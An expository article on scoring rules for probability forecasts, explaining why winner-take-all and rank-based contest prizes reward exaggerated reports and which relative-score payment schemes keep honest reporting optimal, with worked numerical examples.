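# Why rewarding only the top-ranked forecaster discourages honest probabilities

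## Probability forecasts, proper scores and prizes

In a forecasting competition, several people or computer models assign probabilities to events whose outcomes they don't know, such as elections, football matches or the labels of hidden test data, and the best forecaster wins a reward. The organiser compares entries using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and the eventual outcome into a number. Since the 1950s, statisticians have known how to choose this formula so that a forecaster paid according to their score does best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. But when only first place wins a prize, a forecaster can improve their chance of winning by stating a probability they don't believe.

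### Scoring a probability

A probability report is the number between 0 and 1 that an entrant submits for an event. It may differ from what the entrant believes, but the organiser sees only the report and, later, whether the event happened. If someone reports 0.7 for rain and the day stays dry, that does not prove the report wrong. A score must still compare the fraction with a 0 or a 1, and how it does this determines what a self-interested forecaster will report.

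Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau had this problem in mind. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "playing the system": it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect one's score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that would give a forecaster no reason to do this, and he proposed one built on the squared error. In the form that most of the later literature on contests uses, the quadratic score for a report y is

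1 − (y − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Higher is better. A report of 0.7 earns 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way, and the further a report lies from 0.5, the more the score hangs on the outcome: the gap between the two possible scores is 2y − 1 for any report above one half. Brier's own version ran the other way, with low numbers good, and it added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so that it ranged from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no event that is just twice the squared error, which people now usually call the Brier loss.

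The other common choice is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A report of 0.7 for rain scores ln 0.7, or about −0.36, if it rains, and ln 0.3, or about −1.20, if it does not. The best possible score is 0. Someone who gives 0% to the correct outcome scores minus infinity (Metaculus, *Scores FAQ*). The public tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and the forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

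### Why honesty is optimal

Suppose an event has probability θ and a forecaster reports y. With probability θ the event happens and the quadratic score is 1 − (1 − y)²; otherwise it is 1 − y². Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, write out the average:

expected score = θ[1 − (1 − y)²] + (1 − θ)[1 − y²]

= 1 − θ + 2θy − y²

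= 1 − θ(1 − θ) − (y − θ)²

The forecaster controls only the last term. The middle term, θ(1 − θ), measures how unpredictable the event is and is subtracted equally from every forecaster's expected score. Compared with reporting θ, reporting y lowers the expected score by (y − θ)², which is zero when y = θ and positive otherwise.

Nobody knows the true θ, but we can replace it with the forecaster's own belief. The same three lines then show that reporting this belief maximizes the score the forecaster expects. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 0.7, 0.75 from reporting 0.9 and 0.70 from reporting 1.

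However, small misreports barely lower the expected score. Shading a report by 0.1 lowers it from 0.79 to 0.78. The penalty grows with the square of the deviation, so it almost vanishes close to the honest report and does little there to deter a forecaster who has any other motive to misreport.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest only when they report their true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to at least 1952. It is easy to accidentally choose a rule without this property. For example, a linear score awards the probability that the forecaster put on the actual outcome. If the forecaster believes an event has probability θ and reports y, the expected score is θy + (1 − θ)(1 − y). This is a straight line in y, so it peaks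 at one of its ends, and the best report is 1 whenever θ is above one half. *ASEE Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, which applies the idea to multiple-choice exams, shows that a student who is 85% sure of an answer and a student who is 51% sure would both write 100%, so their reports don't reveal the difference in their confidence.

The logarithmic score is proper, unlike the linear score. Its expected value is θ ln y + (1 − θ) ln(1 − y), and setting the slope to zero gives θ/y = (1 − θ)/(1 − y), which holds only at y = θ. Under the quadratic rule, a report that is off by 0.04 worsens the expected score by 0.0016 whatever the belief, but under the logarithmic rule the effect depends on the belief. Reporting 0.54 for a belief of 0.5 worsens the expected logarithmic score by about 0.003, while reporting 0.99 for a belief of 0.95 worsens it by about 0.041, roughly thirteen times as much.

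There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery show how to construct all of them. For a yes-or-no event, any strictly convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1, meaning one that bends upward everywhere, defines such a rule. The curve's height at θ is the expected score of a forecaster who believes the probability is θ and reports it honestly. If the forecaster reports y instead, the expected score is the height at θ of the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at y. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at y, so a dishonest report always has a lower expected score. For the quadratic score, the curve is 1 − θ(1 − θ), and the gap between the curve and the tangent is again (y − θ)².

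### Calibration

The score of a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but a long record can reveal specific faults. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, which is a reasonable result for that band. It followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, so the forecaster had some ability to predict rain but was far too confident when giving it a high probability.

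Calibration alone does not make a forecaster good. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one day from another, and would have averaged 0.79 on the scale used here. The actual forecasts, which separated the wet days from the dry ones, averaged about 0.90.

The quadratic score takes both qualities into account, and one can split it to see how much each contributes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability and shows that

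average Brier loss = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event. Resolution is the average squared distance between the frequency in each bin and f. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the stated probability in each bin and the frequency there. MacKay calls this last term "reliability", although a large value is bad.

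Suppose a forecaster says 80% on fifty days, of which 35 turn out wet, and 20% on fifty other days, of which 15 turn out wet. The overall frequency of wet days is one half, so uncertainty is 0.25. The frequencies in the two groups are 0.7 and 0.3, so resolution is 0.04. Each stated probability differs from the observed frequency by 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.01 and the loss is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22. If the forecaster had said 70% and 30%, the loss would have been 0.21. The difference is again (y − θ)², here calculated from a record of forecasts. The expected calibration error averages the absolute gap instead of the squared one, and here it would be 0.1.

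### Payment and yardstick

A score can serve as a payment that gives the forecaster a reason to be honest, or as a measure of who forecast well. Gneiting and Raftery call these uses elicitation and evaluation. Properness concerns the score as payment. It guarantees that honest reporting is optimal for a forecaster who wants the highest possible expected score, such as someone who receives a dollar per point and cares only about the average number of dollars. Multiplying the payment by a positive constant, or adding a sum that does not depend on the report, preserves this guarantee, but most other changes do not. MacKay advises that a weather forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score and must not depend on the score passing some threshold. Winning first prize in a contest also depends on passing a threshold, which is set by how well everyone else does.

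The quadratic score is also useful for comparing forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues define a forecaster's accuracy as 1 minus the average squared distance between their beliefs and the true probabilities. Averaging the algebra above over many questions shows that an honest forecaster's expected average score equals their accuracy minus a constant that depends only on the questions. So if everyone answers the same questions honestly, ranking them by expected score also ranks them by accuracy. Their actual scores also depend on luck. Gneiting and Raftery stress that forecasters must be compared on the same questions, since otherwise one may come out ahead merely by having had easier ones.

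The choice of proper score also affects who ranks first. In one of MacKay's examples, several people forecast a football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. One gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The Brier score ranks the 50% forecaster higher because the other put so much probability on a draw. The logarithmic score ranks the 55% forecaster higher. It is the only proper rule that ignores how a forecaster spreads probability over the outcomes that did not occur, a result that *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) attributes to work from 1966. This disagreement cannot arise when there are only two outcomes, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that, more generally, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Properness guarantees only that a forecaster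 who knows the true probabilities ranks first in the long run.

Winkler argued in 1969 that, except for the logarithmic rule, a payoff that keeps an assessor honest is not also the right measure of how good the assessor is. He was concerned with a single assessor. Contests add a further difficulty because they use the measure to rank forecasters and then base payment on the ranking.

### Why contests award prizes

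Payment by proper score is rare outside experimental laboratories. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe that most real forecasting settings are competitions, and they give practical reasons for this. A single large prize attracts attention. Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the team that could best predict how its users would rate films, and small payments to every participant would hardly have attracted as much publicity. One payment also costs less to administer than hundreds and can be legally simpler. Another reason may be that proper scores give forecasters little financial incentive to work carefully. At a dollar per point, a forecaster who misses by 0.1 on each of a hundred questions expects to lose only one dollar in total.

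Familiar contests include the Netflix Prize, the machine learning competitions on Kaggle, FiveThirtyEight's American football game, and the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament that named its top 2% "superforecasters" and paid their travel to a conference. A place on a public leaderboard can have the same effect as a cash prize. Not all prize money is awarded by rank, however. Metaculus bases the forecasting share of its $5,000 Metaculus Cup on time-averaged scores.

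A rank-based reward depends on an entrant's rank and not on the size of the score differences. The usual version is the highest-total-wins rule, which gives the prize to the entrant with the highest total score over all the questions. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, call this rule Simple Max, with ties broken at random, and describe it as the most popular way to pick a winner. Entrants who lose narrowly get the same as those who lose badly, so entrants want to maximise their probability of finishing first, and their expected score matters only to the extent that it raises that probability.

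Incentive compatibility is the counterpart of properness for contests. A contest is incentive compatible if an honest report gives an entrant the best chance of winning, whatever the others do. In the strict version defined by Witkowski and colleagues, an honest report must give a better chance than any other report, even for an entrant who suspects that a rival has inside information and that the rival's report would therefore be a clue to the outcome. The highest-total-wins rule does not meet this standard, since an entrant can often improve their chance of the top score by reporting something more extreme than they believe.

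How much that matters depends on the organiser's goal. Witkowski and colleagues name two goals, which are to get honest forecasts and to give the prize to the most accurate forecaster. A government that runs a geopolitical tournament mainly wants probabilities it can use. A company that recruits through Kaggle wants to know whom to hire, and may never look at the predictions again. A contest can meet one goal and miss the other. If the organiser drew the winner's name from a hat, no entrant would gain by lying, but the prize would not reflect skill. In the other direction, Frongillo and colleagues prove that if everyone reports honestly, the highest-total-wins rule is close to the best possible method of finding an accurate forecaster, because the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. That result concerns the accuracy of beliefs, but the organiser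 scores reports. Exaggeration makes the forecasts themselves worse, but it harms the choice of winner only if it changes who comes first.

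## How one prize on one question rewards exaggeration

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two people forecast a single yes-or-no event, and whoever gets the higher quadratic score wins a prize. The first forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.8 and expects the second to report 0.9. If the first forecaster honestly reports 0.8, they win only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report anything above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, so their chance of winning rises to 80%.

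The table compares several reports from this forecaster's point of view, assuming that a coin toss settles ties.

| Report | Expected quadratic score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.84 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 0.91 | 0.83 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% |

The expected score rises smoothly as the report approaches 0.8 and falls smoothly beyond it. The chance of winning changes only when the report crosses the rival's 0.9, where it jumps from 20% to 80%. A report of 0 therefore wins as often as the honest report of 0.8, and a report of 1 wins as often as 0.91.

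The forecaster can do no better than reporting 1, whatever the rival reports. If the rival reports anything lower, reporting 1 wins 80% of the time. If the rival also reports 1, the two tie, and half a chance of the prize is better than the 20% chance from any lower report. The same reasoning applies to every belief above one half, so a forecaster who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure both do best by reporting 1, as they would under the linear score.

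The rival has the same incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 and reports it expects a 90% chance of winning if the other reports 0.8, but only a 10% chance if the other reports more than 0.9. If both respond by reporting 1, they tie whatever happens, and the coin toss decides the prize.

### The premises of the argument

The argument for exaggerating has three premises:

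- An entrant cares only about winning.
- The entrant with the higher score wins, however small the margin.
- On a yes-or-no event, the entrant with the higher report gets the higher score exactly when the event happens.

Each entrant is therefore in effect betting on the event by reporting a higher probability than the rival, or against it by reporting a lower one. Someone who thinks the event more likely than not should report a higher probability than the rival, even if that number is far from what they believe.

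Under every strictly proper scoring rule, a higher report earns more if the event happens and less if it does not. In the tangent construction, the score for a report y is the height of the tangent drawn at y, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not. Because the curve bends upward, moving y to the right raises the tangent's height at 1 and lowers it at 0. Replacing the quadratic score with the logarithmic one would therefore change the margin of victory but not the winner. This depends on there being one question with two possible outcomes. With several questions, the margins add up and can affect who wins.

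An organiser could stop giving the prize automatically to the top scorer, for example by holding a lottery that gives higher scorers better odds. Some randomness is necessary, since Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot be strictly incentive compatible if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner.

The example also assumes that the rival's report contains no information about the event, so the forecaster who believes 0.8 keeps that belief even though they know the rival says 0.9. Real forecasters often learn from each other's opinions, so it is worth checking whether the incentive to exaggerate depends on this assumption.

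We can see how one prize on one question rewards exaggeration in a model that Witkowski and colleagues use for another purpose. An expert and a novice both start from a 50% chance that an event will happen. Each then privately receives a signal that points towards yes or no. The expert's signal is wrong 20% of the time and the novice's 30% of the time, so an honest expert reports 0.8 after a yes signal and 0.2 after a no signal, while an honest novice reports 0.7 or 0.3. Both know the starting probability and both error rates.

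Suppose the novice's signal points to yes and the expert reports honestly. If the novice reports 0.7, they win only when the expert's signal is wrong, which happens 20% of the time. If they report anything above 0.8, they win whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The novice therefore gains by exaggerating, even though they respect the expert's judgment. The expert has no need to exaggerate while the novice is honest, because 0.8 is already the more extreme report. Against a rival who always knows the outcome and reports it, any report strictly between 0 and 1 always loses. Someone who believes 0.8 can win 40% of the time by reporting 1, since they tie with the rival whenever the event happens and win half of those ties.

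Information from a rival can change the direction in which an entrant should misreport. Suppose two entrants start from a base rate of 80%, and each independently receives bad news that lowers their estimate to 60%. If one knows that the other will honestly report 0.6, that entrant can combine the two pieces of news. The odds of the event start at 4 to 1 and fall to 1.5 to 1 after one piece of news, so after both they are 4 × (1.5/4)², or about 0.56 to 1, which is a probability of 36%. The entrant should then report below 0.6, even though 0.6 was their estimate before they considered the rival's report.

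### Caring about the score as well

Few forecasters care only about coming first. Some want their forecasts to be useful, and one whose employer pays for accuracy may also want to beat a colleague. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models this mixture of motives as a game in which two forecasters with noisy private information report on a single event. Each forecaster's utility combines a payment from a proper scoring rule with a bonus for being the better forecaster, and a parameter sets the relative weight of the two. The bonus may be money or something less tangible, such as prestige.

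Lichtendahl and Winkler study competitive forecasters, meaning those who care about relative performance. They consider both the best response to an honest rival and the equilibrium between two competitive forecasters, in which neither would gain by changing their reporting strategy alone. They conclude that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. The investment writer LeCompte, summarising a working version of the paper in *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, reports that more competitive forecasters exaggerate more.

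A simpler game than theirs makes it easy to calculate how much more. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.8, and the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and has no bearing on the outcome. A report of y then exceeds the rival's with probability y. If the event happens, the forecaster wins with probability y, and otherwise with probability 1 − y. Let w be the weight on winning and 1 − w the weight on the quadratic score. The forecaster's expected utility is

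(1 − w)[0.84 − (y − 0.8)²] + w[0.8y + 0.2(1 − y)]

The second bracket is the expected linear score from the previous section. Uncertainty about the rival has turned the step into a straight slope. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives the best report:

y = 0.8 + 0.3w/(1 − w)

With no weight on winning, the forecaster reports 0.8. A weight of 0.1 raises the report to about 0.83, a weight of 0.25 raises it to 0.9, and at 0.4 or more the best report is 1. So a forecaster can care more about the score than about winning and still report certainty.

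Even a tiny weight on winning produces some exaggeration, because a small misreport barely lowers the expected score, while the chance of winning rises in proportion to the misreport. The incentive is weaker for less confident forecasters. With a weight w on winning, a forecaster with belief p exaggerates by (2p − 1)w/(2(1 − w)). If the weight is 0.25, someone who believes 0.6 reports about 0.63, and someone who believes 0.5 has no reason to misreport.

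Anyone who takes such reports at face value will misjudge the forecasters. In this game with a weight of 0.25, the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster reports at 0.9 happen only 80% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that strategic exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and that a decision maker who adjusts for it properly can still get calibrated probabilities. LeCompte therefore advises investors to shift the probabilities they hear from market gurus back towards 50%.

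The adjustment requires knowing how competitive the forecaster is, and it cannot distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same report. With a weight of 0.25, everyone who believes the probability is 0.875 or more reports 1, so a reader cannot tell a belief of 0.88 from one of 0.99. Lichtendahl and Winkler also propose changing the forecasters' motives with what they call joint scoring rules, which are based on the idea of sharing a business. They show that these rules are strictly proper and intend them to make forecasters cooperate.

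### More than two entrants

When three or more people forecast one yes-or-no event, whoever reports the highest probability wins if the event happens, and whoever reports the lowest wins if it does not, so nobody in between can win. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and three entrants honestly report 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The entrant who reports 0.6 has the best forecast but no chance of the prize. Witkowski and colleagues noted in the 2018 version of their work that a perfect forecaster can have zero probability of winning even if everyone is honest.

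The original example also works with any number of rivals. If all of them report between 0.8 and 0.9, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.8 has the lowest report and wins 20% of the time, but would win 80% of the time by reporting 1. Adding questions that everyone answers identically doesn't change this, because it doesn't affect the order of the total scores.

Monroe and colleagues work out an equilibrium in which one entrant knows the true probability and the other knows nothing. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, so the uninformed entrant believes 0.5. If both report honestly, the informed entrant wins 70% of the time. In equilibrium, however, the informed entrant reports 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the true probability, and the uninformed entrant picks 0 or 1 at random. Half the time they pick the same number and tie, which gives each an even chance of winning.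 Otherwise the informed entrant wins with probability 0.7, so its overall chance is 60%.

Neither entrant can gain by reporting a more moderate probability. If the uninformed entrant reported 0.5, they would win only when the informed entrant's extreme report was wrong, so their chance of winning would fall from 40% to 30%. If the informed entrant reported honestly while the other guessed, the informed entrant's chance would fall from 60% to 50%. In this contest, exaggeration by both entrants helps the less informed one at the expense of the better-informed one.

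Monroe and colleagues add that the incentive to exaggerate grows with the number of entrants. If a second uninformed entrant joins and also guesses 0 or 1 at random, an uninformed entrant who reports 0.5 wins only if both rivals are on the wrong side, which happens 15% of the time, while guessing 0 or 1 wins about 28% of the time. With only one rival, the figures were 30% and 40%, so reporting 0.5 has become much worse relative to guessing.

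A larger field also gives some entrants a reason to bet against their own belief. Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a probability of 0.8. If all ten report 1, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning the draw. If one of them switches to 0, that person wins outright whenever the event does not happen, which doubles their chance to 20%. Once eight people report 1 and two report 0, nobody can gain by switching. Each of the eight has one eighth of an 80% chance, and each of the two has half of a 20% chance, so everyone wins 10% of the time. Anyone who changed sides would share with more people and win less often, and anyone who reported 0.8 would never win.

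The average of these ten reports is 0.8, although nobody reported 0.8 and two people reported the opposite of what they think likely. The average would give an organiser a good forecast, but the organiser would learn very little from the reports about what any individual believed. Entrants also have a reason to spend time working out how many others will choose each side, which doesn't improve anyone's knowledge of the event.

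### When the outcome is a number

Extreme reports do so well on a yes-or-no event because the only two possible outcomes lie at the ends of the scale. If the outcome can fall anywhere on the scale, the best way to misreport may be quite different. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a quantity that everyone knows is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Three entrants each report an estimate of its mean, and the prize goes to the one with the highest quadratic score, which is the one whose estimate is closest to the outcome.

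If all three honestly report 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them reports 0.49 instead, that entrant is closest whenever the outcome is below 0.495 and so wins 49.5% of the time, while the other two share the rest. A report y below 0.5 wins with probability (y + 0.5)/2 if the other two stay at 0.5. Reporting 0 wins only 25% of the time, which is worse than honesty, but any report between 1/6 and 0.5 is better than honesty, and the best are those just below 0.5. The entrant gains by moving just far enough from the others to be closest to almost every outcome below 0.5.

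The other two can respond in the same way. If one of them moves to 0.51, the entrant still at 0.5 wins only when the outcome falls between 0.495 and 0.505, which happens 1% of the time, and would do much better by moving outside the other two. No three fixed reports are stable. While there is a gap, an entrant on the outside always gains by moving inwards. Once the reports are close together, someone gains by moving past a neighbour or away from a tie.

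With only two entrants, however, honest reports of 0.5 are stable. Each entrant wins half the time, and one who moves away from 0.5 leaves more than half of the possible outcomes closer to the rival. But honesty is not the best response to every rival report. Against a rival who reports 0.9, for example, a report of 0.5 wins 70% of the time, while a report of 0.89 wins 89.5%.

Crowding affects forecasts in a similar way when entrants have private information. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer study a large field in which each forecaster reports a weighted average of a shared prior estimate and their own private signal. Honest forecasters would set the weights by how informative the signal is. For a certain range of the model's parameters, they find an equilibrium in which everyone puts more weight on the private signal than honesty would require.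 Forecasters therefore report too high a number when their signal is above the shared estimate and too low a number when it is below. Honest reporting would give each of them the best chance of being close to the outcome, but to win they must be closer than everybody else.

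## Which comparisons between forecasters keep honesty optimal

Competition does not always spoil a proper score. An organiser can pay forecasters according to how far they beat their rivals, and each forecaster will still do best on average by reporting what they believe. This method comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Each forecaster receives a relative score, which is their own proper score minus the average score of all the others:

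relative score = s(own report, outcome) − average of s(other's report, outcome)

The second term depends on the outcome, and the forecaster may have no idea how large it will be, but the forecaster's report can't change it. The same report therefore maximizes both the expected relative score and the expected ordinary score, and that report is the forecaster's belief.

The table returns to the forecaster who believes 0.8 and faces a rival who reports 0.9.

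| Report | Relative score if the event happens | Relative score if it does not | Expected relative score | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.080 | +0.320 | 0.000 | 20% |
| 0.8 (honest) | −0.030 | +0.170 | +0.010 | 20% |
| 0.91 | +0.002 | −0.018 | −0.002 | 80% |
| 1 | +0.010 | −0.190 | −0.030 | 80% |

A forecaster who exaggerates to 0.91 usually beats an honest one by only 0.002 and occasionally loses by much more. A winner-take-all contest depends only on who is ahead, while the relative score also depends on the margin.

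The forecasters' relative scores add up to zero, so the losers pay the winners and the organiser needs no budget. Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, calls the rule self-financing for this reason. Kilgour and Gerchak had in mind betting among several people and surveys with a fixed budget.

The payment must be proportional to the relative score. If the organiser instead gives one prize to the entrant with the highest relative score, entrants again have an incentive to exaggerate, because that entrant also has the highest score. An organiser with a single prize can use relative scores to set each entrant's odds of winning it in a lottery, as a later section explains.

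There is little choice about the form of such a payment. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, impose four requirements:

- The payments add up to zero.
- They do not depend on who the entrants are.
- Honesty is best whatever the others report.
- An entrant who changes their report and so raises their own expected payment never raises anyone else's.

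They prove that, if payments vary smoothly with the reports, only relative scores built on a strictly proper rule satisfy all four requirements. The last two requirements prevent the effect of one entrant's report on a payment from depending on another entrant's report, so each payment must be a sum of separate terms, one for each report.

However, relative scores can reward people who know nothing. Suppose two rivals report 0.2 and 0.8. Their average quadratic score is 0.66 whatever happens, while a report of 0.5 scores 0.75, so anyone who reports 0.5 is certain to gain 0.09. In general, reporting the average of the rivals' reports guarantees a gain equal to the variance of those reports. In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out that because of such sure gains, rewards do not necessarily go to the best-informed participants. Honesty is still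 optimal. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to gain 0.18 by reporting it, which is more than the certain 0.09 from reporting 0.5.

### The general condition

The relative score keeps honesty optimal because it has the form

reward = a × (own proper score) + b

where the slope a is positive and depends on neither the forecaster's own report nor the outcome. The other term, b, must not depend on the forecaster's own report, but it may depend on the outcome. Both may depend on what the other forecasters report. For the relative score, a is 1 and b is minus the others' average.

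The slope must not depend on the outcome because the forecaster would then care more about scoring well in one case than in the other. Suppose the slope is a₁ if the event happens and a₀ if it does not. A forecaster with belief p then does best to report

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

Forecasters then multiply the odds they believe by a₁/a₀. This holds for every strictly proper rule, because the two slopes change the expected reward as a change of belief would. If points count double when the event happens, someone who believes 0.5 should report 2/3.

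A reward of this form always keeps honesty optimal, but a few other rewards do too. The logarithmic score, for instance, is a curved function of the quadratic score q, ln(1 − √(1 − q)), and both are strictly proper. Under Gneiting and Raftery's exact test, the reward, as a function of the forecaster's own report and the outcome, must come from a convex curve. An arbitrary curved function of the score will usually fail this test. If an organiser pays the square of the quadratic score, for example, a forecaster with a belief p between 1/3 and 2/3 does best to report 3p − 1. Someone who believes 0.6 should report 0.8, and anyone who believes 2/3 or more should report 1.

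### Dividing by the total

Dividing a fixed prize in proportion to forecasters' scores resembles subtracting the average score, but Lambert and colleagues, who describe a version of this rule, acknowledge that it is not truthful. Its attraction for bettors is that it allows much larger wins on unlikely events. With equal stakes, subtracting the average limits each bettor's winnings to the amount they wagered.

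Take again a belief of 0.8 against a rival's report of 0.9, under the quadratic rule. The rival scores 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it does not. The forecaster's expected share from an honest report is

0.8 × 0.96/(0.96 + 0.99) + 0.2 × 0.36/(0.36 + 0.19) ≈ 0.525

Shading the report to 0.7 gives

0.8 × 0.91/(0.91 + 0.99) + 0.2 × 0.51/(0.51 + 0.19) ≈ 0.529

The best report is about 0.72. The forecaster gains by moving the report towards the less likely outcome because the total is so small if that outcome occurs. At the honest report, an extra 0.01 points adds about 0.006 to the forecaster's share if the event does not happen, but less than 0.003 if it does.

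The direction of the bias from division depends on the rival's report, although Witkowski and colleagues describe it as a bias towards less likely outcomes. Suppose the rival reports 1. If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster gets the whole prize with any report below 1. The forecaster can therefore ignore that case and report just under 1. In one such example from Witkowski and colleagues, someone who believes the probability is 0.5 raises their expected share of the prize from 0.71 to 0.74 by reporting 0.8.

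Lambert and colleagues suggest that dividing each score by the total keeps honesty approximately optimal in large groups, because one entrant then has little influence on the total. This solves only part of the problem, since the total can still differ greatly between the two outcomes. If nine rivals all report 0.9, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 does best to report about 0.56. As the number of such rivals grows, the best report approaches 0.43, which is below 50% even though the forecaster thinks the event is 80% likely.

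Racetrack betting works similarly. In a parimutuel pool, bettors on the winning side share all the money in proportion to their stakes. If $90 is on an event and $10 is against it, a small bet on the event pays about $1.11 per dollar if it wins, and a small bet against it pays about $10. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely should therefore bet against it. In a later paper, *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) show how to turn this pool into the relative score. They multiply everyone's net winnings by the fraction of the money on the winning side, which cancels the division by that fraction in the payouts. They then let bettors report probabilities and score those reports with a proper scoring rule instead of marking each bet right or wrong.

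Skill scores in weather forecasting have the same problem. A skill score divides the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain, by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. Suppose the reference is 30%. Under the quadratic rule, the denominator is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it does not, so the same improvement in score counts over five times as much on a dry day. On a single forecast, someone who believes the chance of rain is 50% maximizes their expected skill score by reporting about 16%.

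Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They add that Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With many forecasts, the reference's average score hardly depends on any single outcome. Adding questions therefore weakens the incentive to misreport in a way that adding entrants does not. A later section examines some methods for training language models that divide by the spread of scores within a group.

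### Thresholds, top places and points for rank

A bonus for reaching a score threshold doesn't keep honesty optimal, even without rivals. Suppose a forecaster receives a bonus if their quadratic score is at least 0.9. If they believe the probability is 0.6 and report it honestly, they score 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so they never get the bonus. If they report 0.7 instead, they score 0.91 when the event happens, so they expect a 60% chance of the bonus. Reporting 1 would work equally well. The bonus changes only at the threshold, so small improvements in accuracy that don't cross it earn nothing.

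When the best k entrants win equal prizes, the others' scores determine the score needed to win, and the direction of the incentive depends on the number of prizes. Suppose ten entrants give ten different reports on one yes-or-no event. With three prizes, the three highest reports win if the event happens and the three lowest win if it does not, so the four entrants in the middle never win. With seven prizes, those four always win. Entrants therefore have an incentive to report closer to 0 or 1 when there are few prizes and closer to the middle of the field when there are many, whatever they believe.

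For example, suppose three people compete for two prizes and the rivals report 0.5 and 0.6. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.8 wins a prize only if the event happens, so their chance is 80%. Reporting 0.55 guarantees them a prize because they finish second either way. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, an online post about tournaments such as Good Judgment Open, warns that prizes for the top places distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions.

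Awarding points for every rank, not just first place, can still discourage honesty. Suppose each entrant gets one point for every rival they beat, and a forecaster who believes 0.8 faces reports of 0.85 and 0.9. An honest report earns two points if the event does not happen and none if it does, an average of 0.4. Any report above 0.9 earns an average of 1.6. Unlike the relative score, which averages the forecaster's margins over the rivals, these points depend only on how many of those margins are positive.

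Changing the number of points for each place cannot make an honest report strictly better than a slightly different one. When rivals' reports on a single event are known, an entrant's place changes only when their report reaches or passes a rival's, so all reports in the same gap between rivals earn the same points. Witkowski and colleagues note that ranking by any proper score has the same problems as picking a single winner, and that many Kaggle competitions award prizes that decrease with rank.

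### Rivals who may know something

Rivals often have information of their own, so their reports tend to be higher when the event is going to happen. A forecaster who does not yet know those reports must treat them as uncertain and related to the outcome. Honesty still maximizes the expected relative score, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, and the forecaster cannot affect the others' average. Against a rival who always knows the outcome and reports it, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a relative score of −0.16 from reporting 0.8 and a lower score from any other report.

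Other schemes are less robust. The definition of truthfulness in the 2008 paper by Lambert and colleagues requires honesty to be best against every fixed set of opposing reports. This suits bettors who would not change their minds on learning what others think, but it lets the organiser use rivals' reports to set the slope a. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster's payment is their quadratic score multiplied by a rival's report. If the rival's report is fixed at any positive number, such as 0.7, the slope is constant and honesty is best. But if the rival always knows the outcome and reports it, the slope is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, so the forecaster should report 1 even if they think the event unlikely.

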